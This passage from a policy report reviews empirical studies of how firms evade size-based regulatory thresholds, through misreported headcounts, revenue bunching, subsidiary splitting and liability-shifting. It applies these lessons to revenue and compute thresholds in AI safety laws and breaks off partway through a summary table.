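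Several findings suggest that firms really did limit hiring. Twelve percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. Yearly hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 just below the threshold, and investment per worker also rose, as if firms were getting more out of a limited staff. Garicano and colleagues thought widespread lying about headcount was unlikely, because employers risked fines and prison, the state had 2,190 inspectors, and workers with contracts and pension rights are hard to hide.

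### The missing peak in the social security records

Employers supply the headcounts in those tax records. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated them for 2002 to 2015 from the declarations that employers send to social security for each worker. If firms had really stopped at 49 employees, both sources would show a peak there, but the peak disappears in the social security data.

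About half of firms reported fewer employees for tax purposes than the rebuilt count showed, even when they were far from the threshold, but the share rose to about 70 percent once the rebuilt count reached 50. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two. The pattern was weaker but still present among firms more than 20 employees above the threshold.

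Random errors in the rebuilt counts could blur a real peak, but they would push firms in both directions. Some firms that truly had 49 employees would appear in the rebuilt data with 48 and seem to over-report by one. Askenazy and colleagues looked for such a group and found none.

Firms could easily lie about their headcount on the tax return because it generally didn't affect their tax bill, so the tax office had no reason to check it. The legal measure of size for works councils was a different figure, the number of full-time equivalents over 12 months within a three-year period. Unions and employees couldn't calculate that figure because they had no access to the details of everyone's contract. They could look up the declared headcount in a public register, so in practice which firms complied depended on that headcount instead.

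The data on works councils support this explanation. Among single-site firms, the share with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent at 50 declared employees, but not at 50 full-time equivalents, the size at which the law applied. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had never reported a works council election to the authorities.

Enforcing the correct measure in court was slow. One firm denied owing its staff a profit-sharing plan for 2005, and some of its workers sued in 2009. France's highest civil court decided the case in 2017, after two auditors counted the staff in different ways. For November 2004, the works council's auditor counted 50.31 employees and the employer's auditor counted 49.98.

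Askenazy and colleagues found little sign that the threshold stopped firms from growing. Firms that declared 49 employees added about as many full-time equivalents in the following year as firms that declared more than 50. Ten years after under-declaring, firms were almost as likely to be above the threshold, by either count, as firms that had declared honestly. Profits were lower just above the threshold, by about 55,000 euros a year for a firm with 50 employees. Partial compliance with the works council and profit-sharing rules could explain about 40,000 euros of that. Part of this money went to the staff, so that part isn't a loss to the economy as a whole.

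False headcounts could also explain some of the evidence that firms really stay below the threshold. If a firm has 51 employees but declares 49 and reports its investment truthfully, its investment per worker appears 4 percent higher than it is. Its hours per worker also appear higher if the total includes hours worked by undeclared staff.

Garicano and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They also ran their model on headcounts and full-time equivalents from social security data, and found a less distinct break at 50 but a similar cost, because their estimate depends mainly on the lower line for larger firms. This result supports the 2.3 percent estimate better than it supports the claim that firms stop hiring at 49. But even the 2.3 percent would measure the cost of rules that many firms ignored. The newer study's growth comparisons also have a weakness, since the firms that under-declared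 had been growing much faster beforehand and may have differed in other ways.

Which explanation is correct affects what a government should do. If firms stop hiring, the problem is the sudden jump in duties, and the legislature could phase them in. If firms only misreport, phasing in the duties gives up protections for workers and gains little growth. It is then better to check the declared workforce numbers against records the state already holds. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a policy brief on the research, calls for more direct monitoring of this kind. France instead softened the thresholds with a new law in 2019, which supporters justified by citing the high cost estimates.

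### India's 10-worker line

An Indian establishment that reaches 10 workers must register with the government, meet safety standards and pay social insurance, among other duties. Amirapu and Gechter (2020), in *Labor Regulations and the Cost of Corruption*, studied this threshold using the country's 2005 economic census, which aims to cover every establishment outside farming, including informal ones. Using a power law as their counterfactual, they found that the number of establishments drops at 10 workers and stays proportionally lower at larger sizes.

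The researchers expected some owners to give the census false numbers, so they added misreporting to the French model. They assumed that each additional hidden worker is harder to conceal than the one before, so an owner with 11 workers can easily claim to have 9, but an owner with 60 can't. The reported sizes of large establishments are therefore nearly accurate, and the researchers could use them to estimate the cost and discard the data near the threshold.

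On this approach, the rules raise labor costs by 35 percent. Taking the reports at face value gives an estimate of 101 percent, so a legislature that relied on it would greatly overestimate how much the rules cost employers.

The study also found that the cost was higher in states with more corruption and lower in states that had limited inspectors' power. Amirapu and Gechter think that corrupt inspectors exaggerate violations to obtain larger bribes. If inspectors had taken bribes to overlook real violations, corruption should have lowered the cost. Government-owned establishments showed no significant increase in costs at 10 workers, which supports the view that the rules caused the drop. The link with corruption is only a correlation, and corrupt states may differ in other ways that make hiring expensive.

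The method can't separate the effects of different rules, so the estimate probably includes duties that begin at 20 workers. It also doesn't capture fixed costs, because they produce the same bulge and shortage of firms near the threshold as firms lying about their size. This is a serious omission for the AI laws, since the cost of an audit or a safety framework is largely fixed.

India has a more controversial threshold at 100 workers. In most states, employers above it needed government permission to lay off staff or close down. Amirapu and Gechter found only a small and statistically insignificant effect at this threshold. The controversy over a rule can therefore be a poor guide to how many firms will avoid it.

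### Spain's 6 million euro revenue line

Spain's threshold is based on yearly revenue, which makes its measure the closest to the one in the AI laws. A special unit of the tax authority, with more auditors per taxpayer, oversees firms with revenue above 6 million euros. Tax rates and procedures are the same on both sides of the threshold, so the only benefit of staying below it is less scrutiny. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunch below the threshold to avoid the extra scrutiny.

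The 2015 working paper by Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez uses accounts from 1995 to 2007 that cover more than 80 percent of registered businesses with revenue of 3 to 9 million euros. Firms near the threshold reduced their reported revenue by an average of 94,000 euros, or about 1.6 percent. Many firms didn't reduce theirs, and those that did reported between 276,000 and 520,000 euros less, a reduction of 4.6 to 8.7 percent.

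The accounts also indicate whether these firms sold less or only reported less. If they sold less, materials and wages should both take a smaller share of revenue just below the threshold than just above it, because a firm that deliberately limits its sales is probably more productive than others of its size. The wage share was lower, but the materials share was higher, which fits firms that hid sales, exaggerated their purchases and paid some wages off the books. Reported taxable profit was about 5 percent of revenue below the threshold and 6 percent above it, and the gap persisted far from the threshold, where bunching couldn't explain it.

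This evidence is indirect. The ratios rule out the possibility that firms responded only by making real changes, but they don't show how much of the 4.6 to 8.7 percent was false reporting. Some firms may have both made real changes and reported falsely.

Firms that sold mainly to other businesses bunched more than shops, restaurants and hotels, even though sales to businesses leave invoices and should be harder to hide. These firms had more to lose by crossing the threshold, because additional auditors can do more with invoices, by comparing a seller's accounts with its customers'. Invoices deter false reporting only if someone checks them, and fewer auditors did so below 6 million euros.

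### Asset lines for American banks

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed additional duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and heavier ones on those above $50 billion. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) found that banks kept their assets just below these thresholds. They used a model of the banks' choices to infer how much the rules cost.

The inferred costs were substantial but significantly lower than those the banks reported. A bank that says a rule costs it $20 million but won't give up $5 million in profit to escape it probably doesn't believe its own figure. Banks have a reason to exaggerate when they lobby against a rule, and so do AI companies. But a bank may also stay above the threshold because shrinking would be difficult or would alarm its investors, and a model that underestimates those obstacles will also underestimate the cost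 of the rules.

A bank can reduce its assets without closing a branch, for example by selling loans, so the date of measurement matters. The act's cap on debit card fees applies to a bank that, with its affiliates, had at least $10 billion in assets at the end of the previous year, so a sale in late December can change its status. Regulators used a four-quarter average for some of the other duties, so a bank must stay smaller for longer to avoid them. The AI laws use a full year's revenue, which is harder to adjust in a week.

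### Public-float lines in American securities law

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed companies to report on their internal financial controls, but the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed this duty for companies with a public float (the market value of shares owned by outsiders) below $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, asked whether the postponements gave companies a reason to stay small.

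Gao and colleagues (2009) found that some companies stayed below the threshold by investing less, paying out more cash to shareholders, reducing the number of shares held by outsiders and disclosing more bad news. Cutting investment changes the business itself, but moving shares from outsiders to insiders changes only who owns it, and disclosing more bad news may change only the share price.

Float excludes shares held by affiliates, so a company becomes smaller on this measure when insiders hold more of it. The AI laws instead count affiliates toward a developer's size, so a company that wants to avoid the duties would have to loosen its ties to its owners, which the studied companies did not have to do.

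Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, examined three rules with float thresholds and found significant bunching at each. According to Columbia Business School's account of the study, they could compare the distribution of company sizes with that in the years before each rule began, so they didn't have to rely on a smooth curve. Companies near a threshold could also reduce their float without shrinking, by borrowing money instead of selling shares.

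The cheapest of the three rules cost 1.2 percent, according to the published abstract. In an earlier version of the paper, Ewens and colleagues estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company a total of 4.1 percent of its market value. They found that these costs did more to discourage private companies from listing than to drive listed companies away, but explained only a small part of the decline in the number of listed companies. Bunching studies that count only the firms near a threshold miss effects like these, because a company that never lists doesn't appear in the data.

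A small peak in the number of companies just below a float threshold doesn't prove that the rule is cheap to comply with. Share prices move every day for reasons that managers can't control, so a company that aims for a float of $74 million may end up at $80 million. If a size measure is expensive to manage or can't be managed reliably, few companies will bunch below the threshold even if compliance costs a lot.

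### Which measures are easiest to manipulate

The studies report different quantities, so the numbers in the table don't rank the rules by severity.

| Study | Measure and line | Estimated response or cost | How firms stayed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano and colleagues | Declared headcount, 50 employees | Labor costs 2.3 percent higher above the line | Less hiring, on the authors' reading |
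| Askenazy and colleagues | Headcount from social security records, 50 employees | No visible peak | False headcounts in tax returns |
| Amirapu and Gechter | Workers in the census, 10 workers | Labor costs 35 percent higher above the line | Less hiring and false reports |
| Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez | Reported revenue, 6 million euros | Firms that responded reported 4.6 to 8.7 percent less revenue | False accounts, at least in part |
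| Alvero and colleagues | Bank assets, Dodd-Frank lines | Substantial costs, but below banks' own figures | Assets kept just below the lines |
| Gao and colleagues | Public float, $75 million | Some companies stayed below the line | Less investment, larger payouts, fewer shares with outsiders |
| Ewens and colleagues | Public float, several lines | Total cost of 4.1 percent of market value for the median company | Possibly more debt and less equity |

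The French tax headcount was probably the easiest of these measures to falsify, because the employer reported it, it had no other use and nobody checked it. The social security count covered nearly the same people, but an employer who left someone out deprived that person of pension rights and risked an inspection for undeclared work. How easily a firm can falsify its size depends less on whether the law counts workers or revenue than on whether anyone else has a reason to want an accurate number.

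Auditing a size measure pushes firms away from misreporting and toward legal adjustments. A listed company can't easily invent its share price, and a bank's supervisors examine its balance sheet, so these firms changed their investment, financing or ownership instead, which costs more than misreporting. Better checking would probably have the same effect elsewhere. It would end misreporting, the cheapest kind of avoidance, and some firms would comply while others turned to more expensive methods.

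The French results also support the economic model's prediction that low penalties lead more firms to ignore a rule than to restructure. They suggest that compliance can depend on the size outsiders can see, even when the law measures size differently.

### Applying the results to AI developers

There are too few frontier developers for a bunching study, because a single company just below the threshold could be there by chance. Suppose there were ten, with revenues between $50 million and $50 billion, spread so that each tenfold range held about the same number. The chance that at least one would fall between $450 million and $500 million is about one in seven.

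Their growth is as great an obstacle as their number. In the earlier example, holding back revenue was worthwhile only for companies that would otherwise have had between $500 million and $525 million. A company that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 20 months to pass through that range. A company that grows by 130 percent a year, as the Chinese developer Z.ai did in 2025, takes three weeks. Because the laws use yearly totals, a company growing that fast has only about a 6 percent chance of ever having a total in that range. There is no obvious counterpart among such companies to the French firms that stayed at 49 employees for two years.

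*Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data* (Marx, 2018) shows that growth can bias estimates of bunching, even in a large study. A firm's size this year depends on its size last year, and some firms drop out of the data when they approach a threshold. Standard methods can count these patterns as bunching, and they overestimated it in data on charities. Marx addresses this by following the same organizations over time.

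There are so few AI developers that a researcher could follow each one. The useful evidence would be a company's earlier sales forecasts, the timing of its large contracts and any change in accounting method as it neared $500 million. This would resemble an audit more than a statistical study and require documents that private companies don't publish.

The percentages from these studies are not a reliable guide to how AI developers would respond. At a $500 million threshold, the Spanish response would equal a reduction of $23 million to $43 million in reported revenue, but the Spanish firms were about a hundredth the size of a firm at that threshold, and hiding sales also reduced their taxes. An AI developer that wants to raise money has an incentive to report more revenue, because investors pay for growth, and false accounts could expose it to a fraud case. Lying about revenue is therefore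 less likely than it was in Spain.

A developer could more plausibly choose between lawful ways of counting revenue. Suppose customers pay $600 million for its model through a cloud company, which keeps 20 percent. Depending on the contracts, accounting rules may treat the developer's revenue as the full $600 million or as the $480 million it receives. The three acts refer to gross revenue without explaining how to treat such sales. The developer could keep the same customers and rewrite its contracts so that only the lower figure counts as revenue.

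The public may also watch the wrong number, as French unions did. AI companies often announce annualized revenue, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. If a developer's monthly sales rise steadily from $5 million in January to $75 million in December, it can announce $900 million in annualized revenue, although it earned only $480 million that year. It would lawfully be below the threshold for the whole of the next year. A less prominent developer could exceed the threshold without any outsider noticing.

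The French firms that under-declared are perhaps the best guide to how young AI developers might behave. They had been growing fast, and many were reaching the threshold for the first time. Most of the under-declaring was temporary, and the firms kept growing while they put off the duties. A few years' delay in forming a works council leaves some employees without representation for a time, whereas one year is long enough to train a frontier model, release it and replace it.

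The average response also matters less for AI than it does in these studies. A works council requirement still mostly works if a twentieth of French firms near the threshold avoid it. But if one of ten frontier developers leaves the upper tier, the effect depends on which one, because it could be the company with the most dangerous model. Estimates from a large population of firms can't predict what a particular company will do.

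The banking result applies better to AI because it concerns what companies say about their costs. The costs banks reported differed from those their behavior implied, which is a good reason to ask for evidence before a legislature raises a threshold in response to complaints about cost.

Training compute is more like the French headcount than revenue is, because the developer calculates the total itself, investors have less reason to insist on an exact figure, and no tax or social security office has a matching record. A model could fall above or below the threshold depending on whether the developer counts failed runs or the computing used to produce training data, much as the French firm did depending on the auditor's method. Cloud bills and chip purchases could provide an independent check, but they are better evidence of how much computing a company could have used than of how much went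 into one model.

The compute threshold may also be the first of the two that researchers can study statistically. Some analysts expect more than 200 models to pass 10^26 operations by 2030. If that happens and developers disclose their totals, there might be enough data to show an unusual number of models just below the threshold. Without disclosure, researchers would have to estimate the totals, and errors of 20 or 30 percent would hide a peak at 9.9 x 10^25.

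## Statistical studies of firms that shift activity into separate companies

A company just below a size threshold may be an independent business or part of a much larger group. Most bunching studies don't distinguish between the two because they count each firm separately. Fewer studies track activity as it moves between legal entities, such as to a new subsidiary, another unit of the same bank, or a small company that takes over dangerous work.

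The firms in these studies split up their activities for one of two reasons. Some wanted to escape a size-based trigger, as would a company that restructured to avoid the $500 million threshold. Others wanted to limit what they would have to pay if their work harmed someone, an incentive that comes from liability law and doesn't depend on any threshold. Only the liability studies measured what happened to safety, so their results may not apply to firms that restructure to avoid a threshold.

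### Japan's tax scheme for small companies

Japan introduced a value-added tax of 3 percent in April 1989. A company normally owed the tax it collected on its sales minus the tax it paid on its purchases. Companies with sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could instead use a simplified scheme, which assumed that purchases came to 80 percent of sales. Companies that used it paid 0.6 percent of their sales, regardless of their actual purchases.

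The scheme was generous to companies that bought less than that. Let s be yearly sales and v the share of sales that the company didn't spend on purchases. The company kept

0.03 × s × (v − 0.20).

For a typical manufacturer, v was about 35 percent, so with sales of 500 million yen it kept 2.25 million yen a year, or about $15,000. If its sales were slightly higher, it would lose the whole amount. A company with sales of 1 billion yen kept nothing, but would keep 4.5 million yen a year in total if it split into two companies of equal sales.

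In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Onji (2009) asked whether large firms had "masqueraded" as several small ones to use the scheme. The data came from a survey of publicly traded companies and their Japanese subsidiaries. The 2006 preprint covers 13,760 corporations in fiscal year 1988 and 15,901 in 1990.

Onji first compared the sizes of these corporations before and after the tax. Their mix of industries, regions and ages had changed, so he gave more weight to the 1990 corporations that resembled those of 1988. After this adjustment, the share with sales between 400 and 500 million yen rose from 3.5 percent in 1988 to 3.8 percent in 1990, while the share between 500 million and 1 billion yen fell from 13.1 to 12.4 percent. Splitting would produce such a fall, because a company in the higher range can bring all of its business into the scheme by splitting once.

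These differences are small, and they disappear if the statistical method averages over a wide range of sizes. But the same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when Japan no longer had a threshold at 500 million yen, showed no change.

Companies that limited or misreported their sales could also have caused a shift in sizes. Onji therefore looked at 7,619 subsidiaries that corporate groups founded between 1985 and 1998. If groups were splitting, more of their new subsidiaries should have had sales below 500 million yen. Subsidiaries founded after the tax began were 7.3 percentage points more likely to be that small than those founded before July 1988, while the reform was still unexpected. Onji attributes 10.7 to 12.7 percent of the subsidiaries founded between July 1988 and March 1991 to the tax.

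The main rival explanation is Japan's bubble economy. Cheap credit and heavy investment led to a surge in new companies of every kind in the late 1980s. Onji therefore studied the proportion of small subsidiaries rather than their number, and adjusted for growth in each industry. The adjustment works only if the boom didn't favor small subsidiaries in particular.

Another test gave mixed results. Firms in industries with a high v had more to gain from splitting, so they should have split more often. The overall size comparison showed no stronger response in those industries, and among new subsidiaries Onji found one only where the parent was also fairly small. The survey didn't record each company's purchases, so Onji used industry averages, which may have hidden part of the pattern.

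### What happened when Japan cut the threshold

In October 1991, Japan lowered the threshold to 400 million yen and made the assumed purchases more realistic. For the average manufacturer at the old threshold, the change to assumed purchases alone reduced the yearly gain from about 2 million yen to 0.5 million. Japan lowered the threshold again in 1997, to 200 million yen.

The share of new subsidiaries with sales below 500 million yen rose by 6.7 percentage points after the tax began, then fell by 4.3 points after the first amendment and by 4.7 after the second. These falls are what one would expect if the tax had caused the rise, but they don't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the 1991 amendment also reduced the benefit of being small.

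The number of extra small subsidiaries being founded peaked 8 to 16 months after the tax began and was already declining between August and November 1990, about a year before the first cut. Newspapers had reported a preliminary plan for the amendment that August, but Onji thinks the decline is better explained by groups having already separated the parts that were cheapest to separate. On that view, most of the splitting that a threshold causes happens within two years, so much of it will already have happened if a legislature moves the threshold later.

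### How the Japanese groups split

The S-Line trucking group, for example, founded a subsidiary in November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house of parliament, with the same company representative, telephone number and address as an existing one. The two had combined sales of 529 million yen, which would have put a single company 29 million yen over the threshold. A third subsidiary, founded in 1990, merged into the oldest of the three in 1994, after the tax advantage had shrunk. Onji estimates that the three companies gained 14 million yen, or about $93,000, over three years.

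Japan had a rule against such splits, but it was easy to avoid. The rule combined a new company with its parent only if the founders had contributed assets instead of cash and related parties closely held the shares. Even then, the new company counted separately in later years if it belonged to a different industry category. In the S-Line case, the group held less than half of the new subsidiary's votes, although the same owner-manager represented all 41 subsidiaries. A control test based only on whether the group held a majority of votes would have excluded this company, while one based on the power to direct management would probably have included it.

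Firms appear to have most often separated their transport operations, which can run fairly independently of a factory. Tax avoidance accounted for about 23 percent of the benefit that transport subsidiaries got from the special treatment of small businesses, compared with 3.4 percent across the economy. In total, the government lost about 22 billion yen to splitting in 1990, or 0.5 percent of what the tax raised.

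Groups set up separate companies to save only $10,000 to $25,000 a year, because separation was inexpensive and the owners kept control. The registration tax on a new company could be as low as 150,000 yen, or about $1,000. This fits the economic model's prediction for laws that count each company separately. The response came mainly from groups with smaller parents. Onji found no significant change among parents larger than the median, perhaps because the saving was too small to matter to them.

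The Japanese results show how corporate groups behave without an effective aggregation rule. They are a poor guide to how many groups would split if the parent had to give up control of the new company, as the hypothetical parent P would.

### Foreign banks in the United States

An American rule on foreign banks did add up a group's subsidiaries, but it left out branches, which are offices of the foreign bank itself and not separate companies. From July 2016, a foreign bank with $50 billion or more in American subsidiaries had to place them under one holding company that met American capital and stress-test requirements. A bank could therefore reduce its total by moving assets from its subsidiaries to its branches, the reverse of what the Japanese groups did.

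*The new US intermediate holding companies* (Kreicher and McCauley, Bank for International Settlements, 2018) compared five banks that had to create a new holding company with a control group of banks that had little to change. The control banks already had a similar American company under American capital rules.

Between the third quarters of 2016 and 2017, the new holding companies' assets fell by about $100 billion, or 10 percent, while the control banks' assets stayed at about $1.3 trillion. Part of the decline appears to have been a transfer to the American branches of the banks with new holding companies. Those branches grew by 16 percent from the end of 2015 to September 2017, compared with 6 percent for the control banks. If those branches had grown by only 6 percent, they would have held $58 billion less.

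The two figures cover different periods, and some assets probably went abroad, so we can't conclude that $58 billion moved to branches and the other $42 billion left the banks altogether. In the home countries of the banks with new holding companies, the share of claims on American customers that banks booked internationally rose from 24 percent in 2014 to 33 percent in 2017. It rose only from 43 to 45 percent in the control banks' home countries. These statistics cover all of a country's banks, so they can't show what any one bank did.

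*Foreign banks' asset reallocation*, by the Federal Reserve economists Paligorova and Temesvary (2021), uses banks' quarterly regulatory filings to track 14 individual banks from late 2014 to early 2018. Compared with the control group, the affected banks increased their branch assets by about 27 percent and reduced the assets covered by the rule by about 20 percent. The second estimate is only weakly significant, which is unsurprising with 14 banks.

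Differences between the affected banks and the control banks weaken both studies. Kreicher and McCauley note that the control banks did more ordinary banking and faced lower capital surcharges for their size and complexity. The affected banks were more active in securities trading, so international capital rules could have led them to shrink anyway. Those rules would explain the decline in their subsidiaries better than they would explain the growth of their branches.

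The banks' new holding companies cut their trading assets by about $50 billion, mostly by selling or moving US Treasury securities, while their holdings of corporate and agency bonds hardly changed. A bank can book a Treasury security in another unit without changing who trades it.

Only a minority of the banks got under the threshold. In 2014 the Federal Reserve listed 17 foreign banks that might need a holding company, and five ended up without one. At least one of the five avoided the requirement by shrinking its subsidiaries. Another had already promised its main owner, the British government, that it would downsize. Most of the measured movement came from banks that stayed above $50 billion and wanted to hold less capital, since the capital requirement grew with the assets inside the holding company.

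The AI laws don't create that second incentive. A developer with $2 billion in revenue has the same duties as one with $20 billion, so it gains nothing by moving only part of its business. But the banks' behavior shows that an aggregation rule leads firms to shift activity toward whatever the rule doesn't count. The three state acts don't count the revenue of a customer or minority investor without control, or computing done by affiliates.

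### Hazardous work and small companies

A company that fears lawsuits has a different incentive to separate. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets does work that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 million in harm. It can expect to pay an average of $5 million a year. If it moves the work to a subsidiary with $10 million in assets, the subsidiary can't pay more than that, so the expected payment falls to $100,000 a year. The victims or the public bear the rest. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

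The parent can keep all the shares in this case, because shareholders normally don't owe a company's debts. The parent also saves more as the possible harm grows. To escape the $500 million threshold, by contrast, P must give up control, and it saves roughly the same amount however dangerous the model is.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied harms that take decades to appear, such as cancer among workers who handled toxic substances. The delay makes it easier to avoid liability, since a small company can close long before anyone sues. Courts and legislatures widened liability for such harms in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins compared how the number of small corporations grew in more and less hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. They estimated that the incentive to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in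 the United States by about 20 percent. In a later book chapter, they suggested that "divestiture may be a significant problem".

This is a large effect to infer from a comparison of industries. The study counted small companies in hazardous industries but didn't observe large companies handing dangerous tasks to them. Much else changed in the 1970s. For example, Congress created a federal workplace safety agency in 1970, and small firms may have expected fewer inspections than large ones. That would also favor small firms in dangerous industries, but because of regulation rather than liability.

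In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) used data on toxic spills to challenge the finding. Strict liability makes a polluter pay even if it wasn't careless. American states had adopted it at different times and in different forms, so Alberini and Austin could compare the same kind of industry under different rules. They found that small firms may have specialized in riskier production, but that their number had not necessarily grown.

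Their study doesn't directly refute the earlier one, because it concerns pollution and state laws instead of occupational disease and a national change. But it suggests that a large firm can shift work to an existing small company instead of creating a new one, as P would if the startup S trained a model for it. A count of companies would miss this kind of shift.

Alberini and Austin also found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of spills, once they allowed for the possibility that spills lead states to adopt strict liability. Without that correction, the law would look ineffective if states adopted it because they had many spills. The same problem could affect early studies of AI safety laws if states legislate in response to incidents.

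### Pollution by subsidiaries after *Bestfoods*

The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *Bestfoods*, which limited when a parent must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution, provides a better test of whether separation makes companies less careful. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts held parents responsible if they controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Others required grounds for piercing the corporate veil. The ruling gave parents new protection in the regions covered by the first group of courts and changed little in those covered by the second.

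In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared industrial plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using the Environmental Protection Agency's records of toxic releases. Their sample had 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They focused on ground pollution, which the cleanup law mainly covers, and compared plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals.

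Ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parent companies had gained protection, and by about 17 percent where the parent was publicly traded. It did not rise at plants with no parent company in the records, so a regional change affecting every plant, such as a local boom, is an unlikely cause. The result also held when Akey and Appel left out each region in turn.

The plants cut back on prevention without producing more or hiring more people. Changes to the production process that reduce pollution, such as modified equipment, became 15 to 17 percent less common. Most of the increase in pollution came from subsidiaries with weak finances and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. This is the pattern expected from the judgment-proof problem, because a parent gains from limited liability only when the subsidiary can't pay.

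The subsidiaries' finances also weakened. The chance that a subsidiary had a high-risk credit score rose by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent. Akey and Appel found no clear increase in the number that went out of business.

The estimated size of the effect may be unreliable. Companies report their own releases, although false reports carry penalties. Comparing plants under the same parent can also exaggerate the total increase. If a parent moves a dirty process from a plant in one region to a plant in the other, the comparison counts both the fall in pollution at the first plant and the rise at the second.

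The study also didn't examine whether companies created more subsidiaries after the ruling. It took existing structures as given and measured changes at the plants once their parents faced less liability. An article by the Strategic Management Society, *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, describes research on structure itself, in which one additional layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39 percent higher toxic emissions. That figure is harder to interpret than the one from the *Bestfoods* study, since groups may add layers because a plant is dangerous, and such a plant would have polluted more anyway.

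### The Texas bond requirement

If companies take too little care because they can't pay for the harm they cause, a government can require them to arrange payment in advance. Texas did this for oil and gas producers under a June 2001 law. From March 2002, every operator needed a bond or similar guarantee when it renewed its yearly license. With a bond, an insurer or bank promises to pay for cleanup, up to a fixed amount, if the operator doesn't.

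*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) compares Texas operators with and without a bond at the same oil price. This was possible because operators had to buy a bond when they renewed their licenses, which some did almost a year before others. The state had assigned each operator's renewal month, so operators couldn't choose when the requirement reached them, and those with different months had similar production.

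Many small operators left the industry instead of buying a bond. The table comes from Boomhower's online appendix and covers firms that were producing before 1997. Each year in the table runs from March to February.

| Size of operator | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 percent | 28.3 percent | 8.4 percent |
| Second fifth | 9.9 percent | 22.1 percent | 6.6 percent |
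| Middle fifth | 8.2 percent | 13.5 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 percent | 9.2 percent | 4.7 percent |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 percent | 7.1 percent | 4.3 percent |

The operators were very small businesses. The smallest fifth had less than about $27,000 in yearly revenue, and the largest fifth started at a little over $1 million. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that insurers set prices based on an operator's finances and safety record, and that the operators that left were those with the worst environmental records.

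Most wells belonging to operators that left kept producing under other operators. Among the smallest three-fifths of operators, 15.6 percent of leases changed hands in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 9 percent in the years around it. For their most productive leases, the rate more than tripled, from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. Boomhower found that most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records, and that the small operators that stayed produced less.

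Environmental outcomes improved too. An operator that goes out of business can leave behind orphan wells, which have no solvent owner to seal them. Departing operators in the smaller four-fifths left about nine orphan wells per hundred leases before the requirement and about three afterward. Violations of water protection rules fell by almost a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by about two-thirds relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

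Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, to rule out a national cause such as a change in oil prices. The effect on departures was about the same, at 7.5 percentage points, but the decline in blowouts was smaller, at about half. Other Texas rule changes in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

The evidence on departures and orphan wells is stronger than that on blowouts. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to particular operators, and measured the decline from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before the first bonds. Operators may well have prepared early, but the measured decline would also include the effect of anything else that made Texas drilling safer from mid-2001.

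The study provides little evidence on whether large companies had been using small ones to avoid liability. State records listed only 1,175 of 10,489 operators as sharing an owner with another operator. Boomhower repeated the main tests with related operators combined, and the results hardly changed. The bond mostly removed independent businesses too small to pay for the damage they caused.

### Sales of old wells to smaller firms

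A later study, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, looked at large companies directly by following American oil and gas wells as companies sold them. Wells with low revenue were sold especially often, and tended to go to companies that also had lower revenue. In later years, the buyers produced about as much oil and gas from these wells as other owners did from similar ones, but were less likely to seal their wells.

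A seller could reply that small firms have lower overheads and can run old wells that a large company would abandon. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (2026) accepts that the sales may save some costs. But if cost savings were the whole explanation, one would expect the buyers to produce more oil and the wells to be no less likely to be sealed when production ends.

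These sales resemble the AI structures more closely than the subsidiaries in the pollution study do, because the buyer and seller have no common owner. No aggregation rule or control test would cover them. However, the asset moves in the opposite direction from the one in structure (d), since the oil company gets rid of a liability, while P wants to use the model that S has trained.

### The limits of bonds

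A bond covers the cost of sealing wells only up to its amount. Texas required $25,000 from an operator with up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells and $250,000 for 100 or more. For an operator with 100 wells, the largest bond provides $2,500 per well, but sealing a well commonly costs tens of thousands of dollars.

The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in 2020 and that a wave of abandoned wells followed. *Fueling Failure*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, examined some of the largest bankruptcies of drilling companies between 2018 and 2020. The companies themselves estimated their environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion but had bought $281 million in bonds to cover them, less than a fifth of the total. Public Citizen chose companies that had failed, so these are the worst cases, but they are also the cases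 in which a state needs the bond.

The Texas bond amounts also have a size threshold. An operator with 100 wells needs $250,000 in bonds, while two operators with 50 wells each need a total of $100,000. Unless the state counts related operators together, a company can lower its bond requirement by splitting, even though the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding liability by holding few assets.

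### Applying the findings to AI developers

The table sets out which incentive each study concerns and what it measured.

| Study | Incentive | What moved | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onji | Tax threshold | Business segments, into new subsidiaries | Not relevant |
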